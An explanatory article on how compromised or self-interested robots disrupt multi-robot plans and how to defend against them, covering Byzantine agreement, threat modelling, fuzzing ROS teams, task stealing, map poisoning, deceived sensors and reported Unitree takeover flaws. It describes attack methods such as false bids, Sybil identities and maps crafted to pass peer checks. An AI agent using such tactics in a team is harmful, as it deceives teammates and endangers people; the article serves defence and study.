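# Compromised and self-interested robots in multi-robot planning: how they disrupt joint plans and how to defend against them

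## How robot teams plan together and what a Byzantine fault is

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that work towards a common goal, such as moving goods through a warehouse, patrolling an area or searching a building. Each robot usually has its own controller, sensors, motors and radio, so the group needs a joint plan that sets out what each robot does and where it goes. Such teams are no longer rare. Amazon runs more than a million warehouse robots, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), and the grocer Ocado used robots to cut its worst-case time for filling an order from over three hours to under 15 minutes, according to *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025). A joint plan works as long as every robot does its part. It can fail when one robot breaks down in an odd way, falls under an attacker's control, or serves an owner whose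 interests differ from the team's.

In a hypothetical warehouse, ten delivery robots carry goods from storage shelves to packing stations and communicate by short-range radio. Someone got into the charging area overnight. The operator thinks the intruder may have reprogrammed up to two robots but doesn't know which ones.

### Four planning jobs

The ten robots first have to divide up the deliveries, which roboticists call task assignment or task allocation. A common method is an auction, in which each robot bids for a job according to how well placed it is to do it. In the centralised version, which *Learning Locally, Communicating Globally* (2022) describes, an auctioneer collects the bids and gives the job to the highest bidder. In 2009 Choi and colleagues published a version with no auctioneer, the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Each robot picks a bundle, which is a set of jobs to take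 on together, and compares bids with the robots it can reach until, as *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) summarises it, they agree on the winning bids. Ten jobs can go to ten robots in ten billion ways if one robot may take several. Finding the best split into bundles is in general NP-hard, as *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) notes, so no known method stays fast as the number of jobs grows.

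Each robot then needs a route. Multi-agent path finding computes routes that let many robots travel at once without colliding, and *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) lists automated warehouses as one use of this. The usual model treats the floor as a graph. Vertices are places where a robot can stand, edges are moves between neighbouring places, and time runs in steps. *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a collision as two robots simultaneously occupying the same vertex or crossing the same edge in opposite directions. The planner looks for collision-free routes that keep down either the makespan (the arrival time of the last robot) or the sum of all travel times.

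Suppose the shortest routes of robots 1 and 2 both pass through crossing H at step 2. Conflict-based search, a standard method, starts from these routes and finds the clash. It then tries two repairs, one that bans robot 1 from H at step 2 and one that bans robot 2, and continues from whichever gives shorter routes overall. The finished plan sets when each robot should be at each point on its route, so a robot that follows the right route one step late can still end up in front of another.

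Routes also depend on the map. Robots exploring an unknown building split it into regions and check in with one another periodically so that their regions don't overlap and they don't miss a room. Map merging combines their partial maps into one shared map. A warehouse already has a floor plan, but the plan doesn't show a pallet that fell over in aisle 6 this morning. The first robot to see the pallet reports it, and the other nine plan around it without having seen it themselves.

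Sometimes the team only needs to agree on one value, such as a speed, a starting time or a meeting point. Robots can do this by consensus, a procedure in which they exchange values until they all hold the same one.

### One planner or many

A central planner is a single computer that receives the robots' reports and assigns their tasks and routes. Because it has every robot's position and goal, it can often find very good routes, sometimes provably the best ones, but large or fast-changing fleets require a lot of computation. Amazon's warehouses work roughly this way. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes robots that carry out tasks issued by a centralised coordinator.

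In decentralised planning each robot decides for itself. Wang and colleagues write the action of robot i at time t as

a_i(t) = δ_i(Ω_i(t)),

where Ω_i is the information robot i has and δ_i is the rule it uses to decide. The formula looks too simple to be worth writing down, but most of the security problem is already in it. Two honest robots with the same rule can make incompatible choices merely because their information differs, so an attacker who wants to split the team only has to make Ω_1 and Ω_2 differ.

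A central planner can handle the computation for ten robots, since researchers routinely test classical path-finding methods with a thousand or more. Its main drawbacks are that it depends on patchy radio and creates a single point of failure. Because it gives all the robots the same plan, a compromised robot can't easily feed two other robots different versions, though it can still mislead the planner about its own position or load. An attacker who takes over the planner, however, controls all ten robots. Some designs are mixed, such as the one in *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation*, where each robot estimates its own costs and a central program assigns the tasks, so the planner relies on numbers that only the robots can produce.

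### Crashed, self-interested and Byzantine robots

How much harm a robot can do to its team depends on what its teammates can still expect of it. An honest robot follows the agreed protocol and sends every teammate the same report of what it measured. Its sensors may err, so it may report that a clear aisle is blocked.

A robot with a crash fault stops permanently. It may be in the way, and another robot has to take over its job, but it sends no false messages. Once the other robots notice that it has gone silent, they can plan around it.

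A self-interested robot works properly but follows its own objective or its owner's. It deviates from the joint plan only when doing so serves that objective, which makes it fairly predictable. It might overstate its distance from an awkward delivery so that another robot gets the job. A designer can change its behavior by changing its incentives.

A Byzantine robot may do anything. It may tell robot 1 that it will take aisle 3, tell robot 2 that it will take aisle 5, and then park across aisle 4. It may also behave correctly for a month before it does this. A robot may be Byzantine because it is compromised, meaning that an attacker controls it, but a hardware fault can have the same effect. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of a faulty unit that puts a marginal signal on a shared wire. Some processors read the signal as a 0 and others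 as a 1, so processors that are working correctly disagree about what they received.

In *BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Martin, Aiyer and colleagues distinguish self-interested, or "rational", nodes, which deviate from the protocol for their own benefit, from Byzantine nodes, which deviate for any other reason. The distinction helps a designer, who can respond to rational nodes with incentives. It is less useful to a robot that receives a false bid, because the bid looks the same whatever the reason behind it.

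The main reason not to treat every fault as Byzantine is that doing so takes a lot of time and many messages. Lamport and colleagues concluded that the only way to reduce this overhead is to assume something about how components fail, for example that a computer may go silent but never answers wrongly. That assumption is false if the intruder in the charging area did reprogram two robots.

### The Byzantine generals problem

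The term "Byzantine fault" comes from a story in which divisions of the Byzantine army are camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must decide together whether to attack or retreat, but some of them may be traitors. Lamport later explained that Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem had received more attention than he thought it deserved, which convinced him that a problem needs a story. He first made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, realised that Albanians outside Albania might be offended.

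The obvious method is for every general to send his opinion to all the others and for each to take a majority vote. This only works if the loyal generals all count the same votes, and a traitor can send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. So the difficulty shrinks to a smaller question, how one sender can get one value across. Lamport and colleagues imagine a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, and they require two things:

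- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Three participants can't meet both conditions if one may be a traitor and the messages are unsigned. To see why, suppose robot A proposes a meeting point, either the north or the south dock, to robots B and C, who then tell each other what A said.

Suppose A is honest and sends "north" to B and C, but C is Byzantine and tells B that A said "south". B must still go north, because honest robots have to follow an honest sender's value.

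Now suppose A is the Byzantine robot. It sends "north" to B and "south" to C, and C truthfully tells B that A said "south". B has received the same two messages as before, so it can't tell the two cases apart and goes north again. C has received "south" from A and a report from B that A said "north", which is what it would receive if A were honest and B were lying. By the same reasoning, C goes south. The two honest robots are now at opposite docks, and extra rounds of questions don't help if A keeps giving each of them the same answer.

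Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, having seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. This result is true, and they cite their 1980 paper for the rigorous proof.

A fourth robot lets the honest robots agree even if one robot lies. A sends its value to B, C and D, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of its three values. If A honestly sends "north" and D lies, B gets "north" from both A and C, which outvotes whatever D sends. If A is the liar, B, C and D all relay honestly, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same decision, using a default when no value has a majority.

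### Three f plus one, and what it means for ten robots

In general, a team with unsigned messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them may be Byzantine. (Lamport and colleagues write m for f.) The proof that fewer are not enough reuses the three-robot case. Suppose six robots had a method that could withstand two liars. Three robots could then run that method by each simulating two of the six. One Byzantine robot among the three would control only two simulated robots, which the method can withstand, so the three could agree despite one liar. Since three robots cannot do this, no such method exists for six.

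Settling for approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of participants needed. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he orders. If three generals, one of them a traitor, could do this, they could also reach exact agreement, because the commander could name one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". Exact agreement is impossible for them, so approximate agreement is too.

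In the warehouse, the team needs seven robots to tolerate two compromised ones (f = 2) and ten to tolerate three (f = 3). The team of ten therefore has three more robots than it needs for the two suspects, and it could tolerate a third compromised robot only if all ten took part. Tolerating a fourth would require thirteen robots. The formula does not determine f, however. The operator's "up to two" is a judgement about the intruder, and the guarantee no longer holds if four robots are actually compromised.

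The number of messages also grows quickly. In the unsigned algorithm with ten robots and f = 2, the sender sends nine messages, each of the nine receivers passes its copy to eight others, and each of those passes it to the seven robots that haven't handled it. Conveying one robot's value therefore takes 9 + 72 + 504 = 585 messages, and ten times as many if every robot has something to announce. With f = 3, a single value takes 3,609. Robots can reduce the total by combining messages, but the algorithm is better kept for rare decisions than used for every turn at a crossing.

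Robots can tolerate more traitors if they sign their messages. A digital signature is a code that the sender attaches to a message, which others can check but can't forge. In the three-robot example, if A is honest, C can't misquote it, because C can't produce a "south" with A's signature on it. If A is Byzantine and signs both "north" and "south", B and C swap the two messages and see that A contradicted itself. Both then apply the same fixed rule and go to the same dock. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' algorithm works for any number of traitors, though with fewer than two honest members there is no agreement left to reach.

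An attacker who controls a robot probably controls its signing key too, and can use it to sign false messages. Signatures on old messages stay valid, so messages need sequence numbers to stop a robot from resending old ones as new. The most important limit is that agreement on what a robot said doesn't make it true. If robot 4 signs a report that aisle 6 is blocked, the other nine can all agree that it sent the report even if the aisle is clear. Lamport and colleagues acknowledged this limit and recommended several separate input devices for any value that matters.

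### Why robots are not servers

Server operators have a standard way to handle Byzantine faults, which is to run the same program on several machines and take a vote on the output. Gandhi and colleagues explain why this works poorly for robots. If all the copies run on one robot, an attacker who gets hold of that robot can compromise them all. If they run on other robots, the radio links between them keep changing and are too slow for the control loop that steers the wheels. A robot that briefly lost contact with its copies could crash even without an attacker.

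Robots also sense things that no other robot can check. Gandhi and colleagues imagine a compromised robot that reports a strong wind from the right as an excuse to drift left. Only its own sensors could show that the report is false. They surveyed 34 published protocols for robot teams and found some variant of this weakness in all of them, because the group acts on local reports that the other robots often can't verify.

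The 1982 algorithms assume that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected, which in practice takes time limits and synchronised clocks. Radio may not meet these conditions. For example, a robot behind a row of steel shelves may lose messages several times an hour. The unsigned algorithm also needs many links between robots. For f = 2, every robot must have at least six direct neighbours, with separate relay paths from those neighbours to everyone else, although Dolev found an algorithm that needs fewer links. Fault tolerance therefore depends on how many robots can reach one another, which can be fewer than the fleet list shows. If ten robots drift into two groups of five, out of each other's range, and both compromised robots are in the same group, that group can tolerate only one compromised robot but contains two. With signatures,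 the honest robots only need to stay connected through other honest robots.

When robots have to move, whether a team can tolerate a Byzantine member depends on timing as well as the number of robots. Agmon and Peleg (2006), in *Fault-Tolerant Gathering Algorithms for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, studied gathering, in which all the non-faulty robots must end up at one point within finite time. Three robots can't do this when one is Byzantine and they act asynchronously, each at its own pace. For robots that move in lockstep, Agmon and Peleg give an algorithm that works for teams of three or more with at most one faulty member.

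Robots can also hit things. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, identifies direct physical harm as what distinguishes failures of embodied AI from failures of purely digital systems. Servers can largely contain the damage from a faulty server by ignoring its messages, but a faulty robot keeps driving even when the other robots ignore it. Ocado's warehouse robots can move at 8 metres per second, so a one-second delay in cutting the motors means up to 8 metres of travel towards a shelf or another robot.

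## Working out what one compromised robot can do to a plan

The operator suspects two of the ten delivery robots, but a compromised robot could do anything from inflating a bid to ramming a shelf, and these attacks need different defences. Security engineers start with a threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. A defence is guaranteed to work only against the attackers in its threat model, so anything the operator forgets to include stays undefended.

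### Writing the threat model

The operator needs an upper limit on the number of compromised robots and a reason to believe it. Gandhi and colleagues assume an attacker who compromises up to f robots, for example during a short visit to where they are stored, much like what happened in the charging area. The attacker can reprogram a robot's main controller but has no time to change its hardware, so a simple chip with a permanent program still works afterwards. An attacker with the time and tools to change the hardware falls outside this model, as they acknowledge.

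The threat model also has to cover what a compromised robot can send. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems*, assume that one robot is malicious and can change or withhold any message it sends at any moment. It can also accept a job and not do it. The operator should assume the same of both suspects, since nothing about the break-in suggests that the intruder would tamper with bids but not position reports.

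Two compromised robots may also collude. Suppose the team treats an aisle as blocked once two robots have reported it. One compromised robot can't close aisle 6 by itself, but robots 4 and 9 can if they both report it falsely. To guard against f colluding robots, the team must require reports from f + 1 robots, which is three here, so that at least one of them is honest.

Counting witnesses only works if each witness is a separate robot. In a Sybil attack, one robot uses false identities to pose as several, so robot 4 could supply all three reports. The 3f + 1 rule has the same weakness. A fixed fleet list with a different secret key for each robot makes false identities much harder to create, though a compromised robot can still share its key with an accomplice.

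Whether a threat model should include physical harm depends partly on its purpose. Deng and colleagues leave out collisions and blocked paths because, they argue, these attacks are less stealthy and people monitoring the robots could easily detect them. That is reasonable in a study of false messages, but it would be a bad choice for a warehouse, where someone may not notice a robot driving at a packing station until it arrives.

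It also helps to record how the attacker got in separately from where the damage appears. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on robots this way, by the first trust boundary that the attacker breaks. A delivery robot may stop in a clear aisle because an attacker fooled its camera or because another robot sent it a false map, and better cameras would fix only the first problem. The paper collects 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, mostly for robots that run on large AI models, and finds that trust between robots has received comparatively little study.

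### Searching for the lies that matter

A threat model allows the attacker a huge number of lies, most of which do no harm. A robot that misreports its position by a centimetre won't change which robot gets which delivery. Deng and colleagues built a method that automatically searches for harmful lies in teams that run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source platform that passes messages between a robot's programs.

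The search uses fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it altered inputs. Ordinary fuzzing mainly looks for crashes. In a robot team, every program can run without crashing while all the robots wait forever for a job, so the tester must first define what counts as failure.

Deng and colleagues write these definitions in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. It adds the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Two of their requirements are:

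always: d(t) ≥ d_s

eventually, within time T: ‖x(t) − x_g‖ ≤ ε

In the first requirement, d(t) is the distance from a robot to the nearest obstacle at time t, and d_s is the smallest safe distance. The second requires a robot at position x(t) to come within ε of its destination x_g before the deadline T. Others limit speed and acceleration, or require the battery to stay above zero until the robot arrives. Some depend on the job, such as mapping a given share of a building in time.

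The advantage over a plain pass or fail is that each requirement also yields a number, its robustness, which measures how close a run came to breaking it. For "always", the number comes from the worst moment of the run:

robustness = smallest value of d(t) − d_s

If the safe distance is 0.5 metres and the closest two robots come is 0.8 metres, the robustness is 0.3. If the closest they come is 0.4 metres, the robustness is −0.1, and a negative value means a violation. For "eventually", the robustness is measured at the best moment instead, because one success is enough. A robot that must get within 0.2 metres of its packing station but gets no nearer than 3 metres scores −2.8.

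The tester then works out which messages a bad robot controls. ROS programs publish messages under named topics, and other programs subscribe to the topics they need. Deng and colleagues run the team in simulation and draw a graph of which program sends what to which. They mark the programs on the compromised robot and keep only the messages that those programs send to other robots or to the central planner. Across the multi-robot packages for ROS they found six common types:

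- position and speed
- status, such as "active" or "idle"
- maps
- the reward a robot expects from a task, which serves as its bid
- tasks or goals
- planned paths

In the warehouse, this step would produce a list of everything the other eight robots and the planner accept from a suspect robot. The list would be useful even without the rest of the method.

The fuzzing itself repeats four steps for each requirement:

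1. Take one message that the compromised robot controls and alter it.
2. Run the whole team in the simulator with the altered message.
3. Compute the robustness of the run.
4. If it is negative, save the message as a successful attack. If it is positive but lower than any value so far, keep the altered message and make the next change to that one.

The last step makes the search much better than guessing. Suppose a false position report leaves two robots 0.7 metres apart instead of 0.8. The run is still safe, but the fuzzer keeps the change and builds on it, and after several more changes the robots may come within 0.4 metres. A search that recorded only passes and failures would have discarded the first change.

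The fuzzer can drop any message, and its other alterations depend on the message type. It replaces a position or a bid with a random permitted value, and a status with a different one. Maps have too many cells for random changes to be efficient, so the fuzzer tries an entirely empty map, an entirely full one, or changes to a region some distance from the robot.

Deng and colleagues ran the fuzzer on five typical robot-team programs and inspected the causes of the failures by hand. Finding no failures in such a search would not prove that a team is safe, because the search may have missed a combination of lies. They say the method extends easily to several Byzantine robots, but their tests use only one, so an operator who suspects two robots would also have to search for joint lies.

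### Stolen tasks, poisoned maps and altered orders

Deng and colleagues sort the weaknesses they found into three classes of attack, the first of which is stealing task assignments. A central planner typically gives a job to a free robot near the target, so a compromised robot can claim to be free and nearby. In an auction, it can announce an unbeatable bid. Either way, it wins the job and then doesn't do it. This is worse than refusing, because the planner would give a refused job to another robot.

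When robots explore a building together, a compromised robot can poison their merged map. The standard ROS packages for map merging combine the robots' maps without checking that they are correct, so if one robot marks empty floor as occupied, the merged map shows a wall where there is none. The false report of a pallet in aisle 6 of the warehouse is a smaller version of this attack.

The third class, altering forwarded tasks, applies when robots relay orders to one another because no sender can reach the whole team. A compromised robot changes an order before passing it on, and every robot after it carries out the wrong order. If the warehouse relays delivery orders this way to get past its steel shelves, signatures on the original orders would let the robots detect the change.

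### What the attacks cost

To measure the damage, Deng and colleagues simulated teams of three to five wheeled TurtleBot3 robots in a room 14 metres square, divided into compartments. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results. They compared each team under attack with a team of honest robots and with a team in which one robot did nothing and sent no messages. The second comparison shows how much harm a bad robot does by lying, beyond the loss of its own labour.

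In the navigation job, a central planner sent the robots to a series of destinations. In the exploration job, it sent them to map the room. The table gives the increase in mission time compared with a team of honest robots.

| Robots in the team | Navigation, one idle | Navigation, one stealing tasks | Exploration, one idle | Exploration, one stealing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.1% | never finishes | 18.2% | 55.5% |
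| 4 | 23.0% | never finishes | 12.9% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 11.5% | never finishes | 4.2% | 30.8% |

In navigation the task-stealing robot left the team with no destination reached. In exploration the team always finished, but late.

If the robots shared the work perfectly, losing one would lengthen the mission by 50% for a team of three, 33% for four and 25% for five. The idle robots lengthened it by less than this in every case, so the robots evidently weren't each doing a full robot's work to begin with. The task-stealing robot in exploration lengthened it by more than this in every case, so it was wasting its teammates' time as well as its own.

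The results for the two jobs differed so much because the planner assigns work differently in each. In navigation, it gives each new task to the idle robot closest to the target. A robot that always claims to be idle and closest wins every task, and nothing stops it from holding all of them. In exploration, the planner assigns several unexplored areas at once, and each robot can take only one at a time, so the compromised robot blocks one area while the honest robots map the rest.

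A team can also fail this way without a central planner. Deng and colleagues tested exploration in which the robots bid for areas among themselves, and that team failed too, because the auction offered only one area at a time and the compromised robot won every round. The damage depends on whether one robot can hold all the work on offer. If the warehouse planner limits each robot to one open delivery, the two suspects can hold up only two deliveries at a time. They may well pick the two most urgent ones, but the other robots keep working.

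Deng and colleagues didn't simulate these jobs with ten robots, but an idle robot should matter less in a larger team. Even when the work divides perfectly, losing one of ten robots makes a job take about 11% longer, and losing two makes it take 25% longer. Adding robots doesn't give this protection against a robot that steals every task.

Map poisoning did more damage to the centrally planned exploration than task stealing did. With three robots, map accuracy rose normally until the attack began at 40 seconds, then fell almost to zero and never recovered. The planner could no longer compute correct routes, and the mission failed. In the auction-based version, each honest robot kept using its own correct map, so exploration took about as long as usual, and completion time alone would not have revealed the attack. However, merging the maps at the end failed, and the team produced no map.

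A fourth design, in which robots merged maps only after meeting and confirming that their maps overlapped, did better at first. A crudely false map never passed this check, so the final map stayed accurate, although the job took longer. But confirmation by a second robot is a good defence only for places that robot has seen. The compromised robot then tried a map that was correct nearby and false far away, where no other robot was likely to look. It used this map to join a group and corrupted the group's shared map, and the remaining honest robots could no longer merge their maps with it.

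The last simulations used 10 to 20 tiny robots that had to form patterns such as a line. Even the idle robot spoiled the pattern, because its neighbours measured their positions from it. Altered orders distorted the pattern further.

Deng and colleagues then repeated the task-stealing and map-poisoning attacks with three real TurtleBot3 robots in a maze of 2.5 by 5 metres. The same missions failed as in simulation. Central exploration under task stealing took 27.7% longer, half the 55.5% increase in the simulated team of three. They describe the results as generally consistent, which is fair for which missions failed. The size of a delay evidently depends on the building, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be used directly to budget for delays in a warehouse.

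The simulations also made defense easier by assuming that the planner or the honest robots always knew which tasks were really complete. A real planner may have to rely on the robots' own reports. In another example from the study, a compromised patrol robot falsely reports that it has passed several checkpoints, so the control station drops them from the other robots' routes and no robot ever visits them. Similarly, a warehouse robot could report a parcel as delivered when it is still on the shelf. A scanner at the packing station would catch this because it doesn't depend on the robot's report.

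Deng and colleagues suggest checking messages against physical limits. A robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second that reports its position every half second can't have moved more than 1 metre between reports. A robot that claims to be next to every new target would soon break this limit. The check wouldn't catch a robot that reports its position truthfully but lies about being idle, and an attacker who knows the limit can keep its false reports just below it.

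### Reports that nobody else can check

The survey by Gandhi and colleagues found the same reliance on unverifiable reports in all 34 protocols it covered, which suggests that these attacks reflect more than careless programming in five ROS examples. Eleven of the protocols were for warehouses, nine for defending a perimeter, five for transport, five for tracking a target and four for surveillance or mapping. Compromised warehouse robots could delay goods, misplace them or block other robots. In perimeter defence, compromised robots could open a gap by lying about where intruders are.

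The survey shows that the weakness exists, but not how much damage it would do in each protocol. Gandhi and colleagues simulated an attack on one of them, a flocking protocol in which robots travel together while keeping a safe distance from one another. Ten of the 125 robots were compromised. They posed as other robots and falsely reported those robots' positions as between the honest robots and the destination. The honest robots stayed back to avoid collisions that would never have happened. Even honest robots that had no contact with a compromised robot went astray, because they reacted to neighbours that did.

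An attacker who controlled 8% of the flock could therefore stop much of the rest from arriving, even though every honest robot followed the rules. The attack worked because the safety rule made robots avoid every reported obstacle, including ones that didn't exist. The attack also used false identities, so the simulation doesn't show what the same ten robots could have done without them.

### Honest robots with deceived sensors

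An attacker can also put false information into a plan without compromising any robot's software. Many robots use a trained vision model to recognise objects, and small changes to the image can make the model miss an object or get its position wrong. The robot then reports the wrong position.

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, studied how such an error spreads through a team of two small quadrotor drones. Each drone estimated its own position from where a parked ground vehicle, used as a landmark, appeared in its camera, then sent the estimate to the other by radio. The drones were supposed to stay 0.9 metres apart as they moved. The researchers corrupted drone 2's detections in 15 of the 16 experiments, while drone 1's detections were always correct.

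Each drone steers by comparing its own position with its neighbours', after subtracting the place each one should have in the formation. If δp_i is the error in drone i's position estimate, the unwanted part of its acceleration is

u_i = −α Σ_j (δp_i − δp_j),

where the sum runs over the neighbours it communicates with and α sets how strongly it reacts. Drone 1 has no error of its own, so the formula reduces to α δp_2. With the experimenters' value of α, about 0.73, a half-metre error in drone 2's estimate gives drone 1 an unwanted acceleration of about 0.36 metres per second squared. The honest drone with the good camera goes off course because it believes its neighbour.

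Eleven runs tested missed detections, with the uncorrupted run as the baseline. The root-mean-square error in the drones' spacing was 0.06 metres in the baseline. It rose only to 0.10 metres when drone 2 had an 80% chance of missing the vehicle at each attempt, but reached 0.62 metres at 95%. The drones coped with most misses because each had a Kalman filter, a program that predicts position from the robot's motion and corrects the prediction whenever a measurement arrives. Long gaps did more harm than scattered misses. At the same 40% miss rate, the filter's accumulated uncertainty was nearly three times as high when the misses came in longer streaks.

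False detections did more harm than moderate rates of missed detections. In four runs, the experimenters added ten fake outlines around the vehicle and gave them higher confidence scores than the real one. The spacing error was between 0.12 and 0.25 metres. About 11 seconds into one run, the filter locked on to the wrong outline, and the drones' coordination drifted badly. The extra outlines also slowed drone 2's processing.

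This is a small test. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani inserted the errors by hand instead of altering real camera images, and they had switched off the part of their system that looks for compromised robots. But the formula doesn't depend on these test conditions, and a robot with more deceived neighbours has more error terms in its sum.

A second, independent source of position data helps a robot detect false positions. Liu, Liu and Song (2021), in *Resilient Time-Varying Formation Tracking for Mobile Robot Networks under Deception Attacks*, designed a method for robots in formation that receive false global positions. The method detects the attack by comparing position estimates statistically, and the robots then recover their positions by locating themselves relative to one another. This recovery presumably works best when some of the robots still have accurate positions.

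Deceived sensors complicate the choice of f. An intruder who reprograms robots has to reach each one, but a misleading sign at the end of aisle 3 can deceive every robot that drives past it. A deceived robot looks to its teammates much like one that sends false reports deliberately, except that it tells them all the same thing. If the operator's threat model includes tampering with the floor markings, it is no longer safe to assume that at most two position reports will be false.

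### Compromises of commercial robots

The warehouse break-in is invented, but researchers have taken over commercially available robots. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports a flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. The flaw, in the Bluetooth interface for setting up Wi-Fi, gave an attacker complete control of several Unitree models, including the G1 humanoid and the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots. According to the researchers, an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range without human help. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautioned that real spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and run their robots.

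A separate audit of the G1, led by the roboticist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, found more problems. According to *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026), the robot sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Because of its fixed keys and security mechanisms, an attack that worked on one unit would also work on others.

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a new way to take over a Unitree G1 from Bluetooth range. He also showed that a compromised robot could attack another, but he tried this on only two robots in the same room (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). Unitree had by then fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service. According to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026), at the time of disclosure nobody had publicly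 confirmed a corrected version of the robot's own software, and it was unclear whether other models were affected.

These were all demonstrations by researchers, not criminal attacks on working fleets. They are still a serious problem for anyone choosing f, because setting a limit such as "up to two" means assuming that compromising a third robot takes about as much effort as the first two. When every robot runs the same software and can infect its neighbours, the third may take no effort. Central control can also make many robots fail together, even without an attacker. Deng and colleagues mention a drone light show in Chongqing in January 2021, where a small bug in the main control computer caused up to 100 drones to lose control and hit a building.

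A flaw of this kind is especially dangerous in the charging area, because all ten delivery robots stand there for hours within Bluetooth range of one another. If the intruder could have used such a flaw, all ten may be compromised, and then no voting rule can help. So before relying on f = 2, the operator should find out whether the robots accept wireless commands while charging, and compare the software on all ten with a known good copy. The two suspect robots can't do that check themselves, because a reprogrammed robot can falsely report the expected software version.

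## How goal conflicts arise between robots

Robots can disrupt a joint plan without being attacked if their objectives are incompatible. A goal conflict exists when no joint plan can fully meet every robot's objective. Conflicts can arise when several robots need the same resource, their owners have different interests, their individual rewards don't add up to the team's, several users give incompatible instructions, or an attacker alters a robot's goal. The operator needs to know the source because different conflicts can need different fixes. For example, a priority rule can clear a blocked aisle, but it won't restore the goal of a robot that someone has reprogrammed.

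### Two robots and one narrow aisle

Suppose robot 1 has a parcel for the north dock and robot 2 has one for the south dock. Both deliveries can succeed, but the robots arrive at opposite ends of aisle 3, which is wide enough for only one. If each robot considers only its own trip, they can deadlock, with each blocking the other. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies places like this, including doorways and corridor intersections, where traditional navigation methods for robot teams do poorly. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) addresses such deadlocks for robots that have no central planner and don't communicate explicitly.

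The conflict shows up in a plan as a delay or a detour. *Game-Theoretic Approach for Non-Cooperative Planning* (Jordán and Onaindia, 2015) presents a model that predicts which. Each robot starts with a few ready-made plans and benefits less from a plan the longer it takes. The program simulates the plans step by step, with each robot either taking its next action or standing still, and picks a combination in which no robot could do better by changing only its own choice. A robot carrying frozen food might take a detour where a robot carrying paper would wait. The number of possible plans grows exponentially, so the method only suits small situations such as a single junction.

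A simpler way to check the whole floor is to compute each robot's best route as if it were alone, then flag every pair of robots whose routes conflict. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) defines a conflict as two robots' preferred trajectories clashing for at least a set length of time. Real robots run late, so the designer should repeat the check with some departures delayed.

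A small game models what happens at aisle 3 if the robots can't communicate. Each robot chooses to enter or wait, and the table lists robot 1's loss, then robot 2's.

| | Robot 2 enters | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 enters | 10, 10 | 0, 3 |
| Robot 1 waits | 3, 0 | 5, 5 |

If both robots enter, they meet in the middle and have to back out. If both wait, they waste time and still have to decide which one goes first.

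An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither robot can reduce its loss by changing only its own choice. If robot 2 enters, robot 1 does better to wait (3 instead of 10). If robot 2 waits, robot 1 does better to enter (0 instead of 5). The same is true for robot 2, so there are two stable outcomes in which each robot makes a definite choice: robot 1 goes first, or robot 2 does. The robots can't tell from the game alone which of the two to expect. The same problem arises in Jordán and Onaindia's program when either robot could wait. The program favours whichever robot it considers first, so Jordán and Onaindia choose the order at random.

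There is also a stable outcome in which both robots choose at random. Suppose robot 2 enters with probability p. Robot 1's expected losses are

entering: 10p

waiting: 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p

Robot 1 is indifferent between entering and waiting only if their expected losses are equal, which gives 12p = 5, or p = 5/12. By symmetry, robot 1 also enters with probability 5/12. Both robots enter and block the aisle in (5/12)² = 25/144 of encounters, or about 17%. Both wait in another 34%, so only about half of encounters go smoothly. Each robot loses 10 × 5/12, or about 4.2, on average.

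Even a robot that always gave way to one that always entered would do better than this, losing only 3 per encounter. If the two took turns, each would lose 1.5 on average. Making the robots less selfish doesn't solve the problem. If both minimised their combined loss, each would still do best to enter when the other waits and wait when the other enters. They need a rule for who goes first, and self-interested robots also need an incentive to follow it.

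### Owners, rewards, users and attackers

Robots with different owners may share a goal and still disagree about how to reach it. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents deliver medical aid after an earthquake for a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity prefers to distribute it by need, the governments want their own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down.

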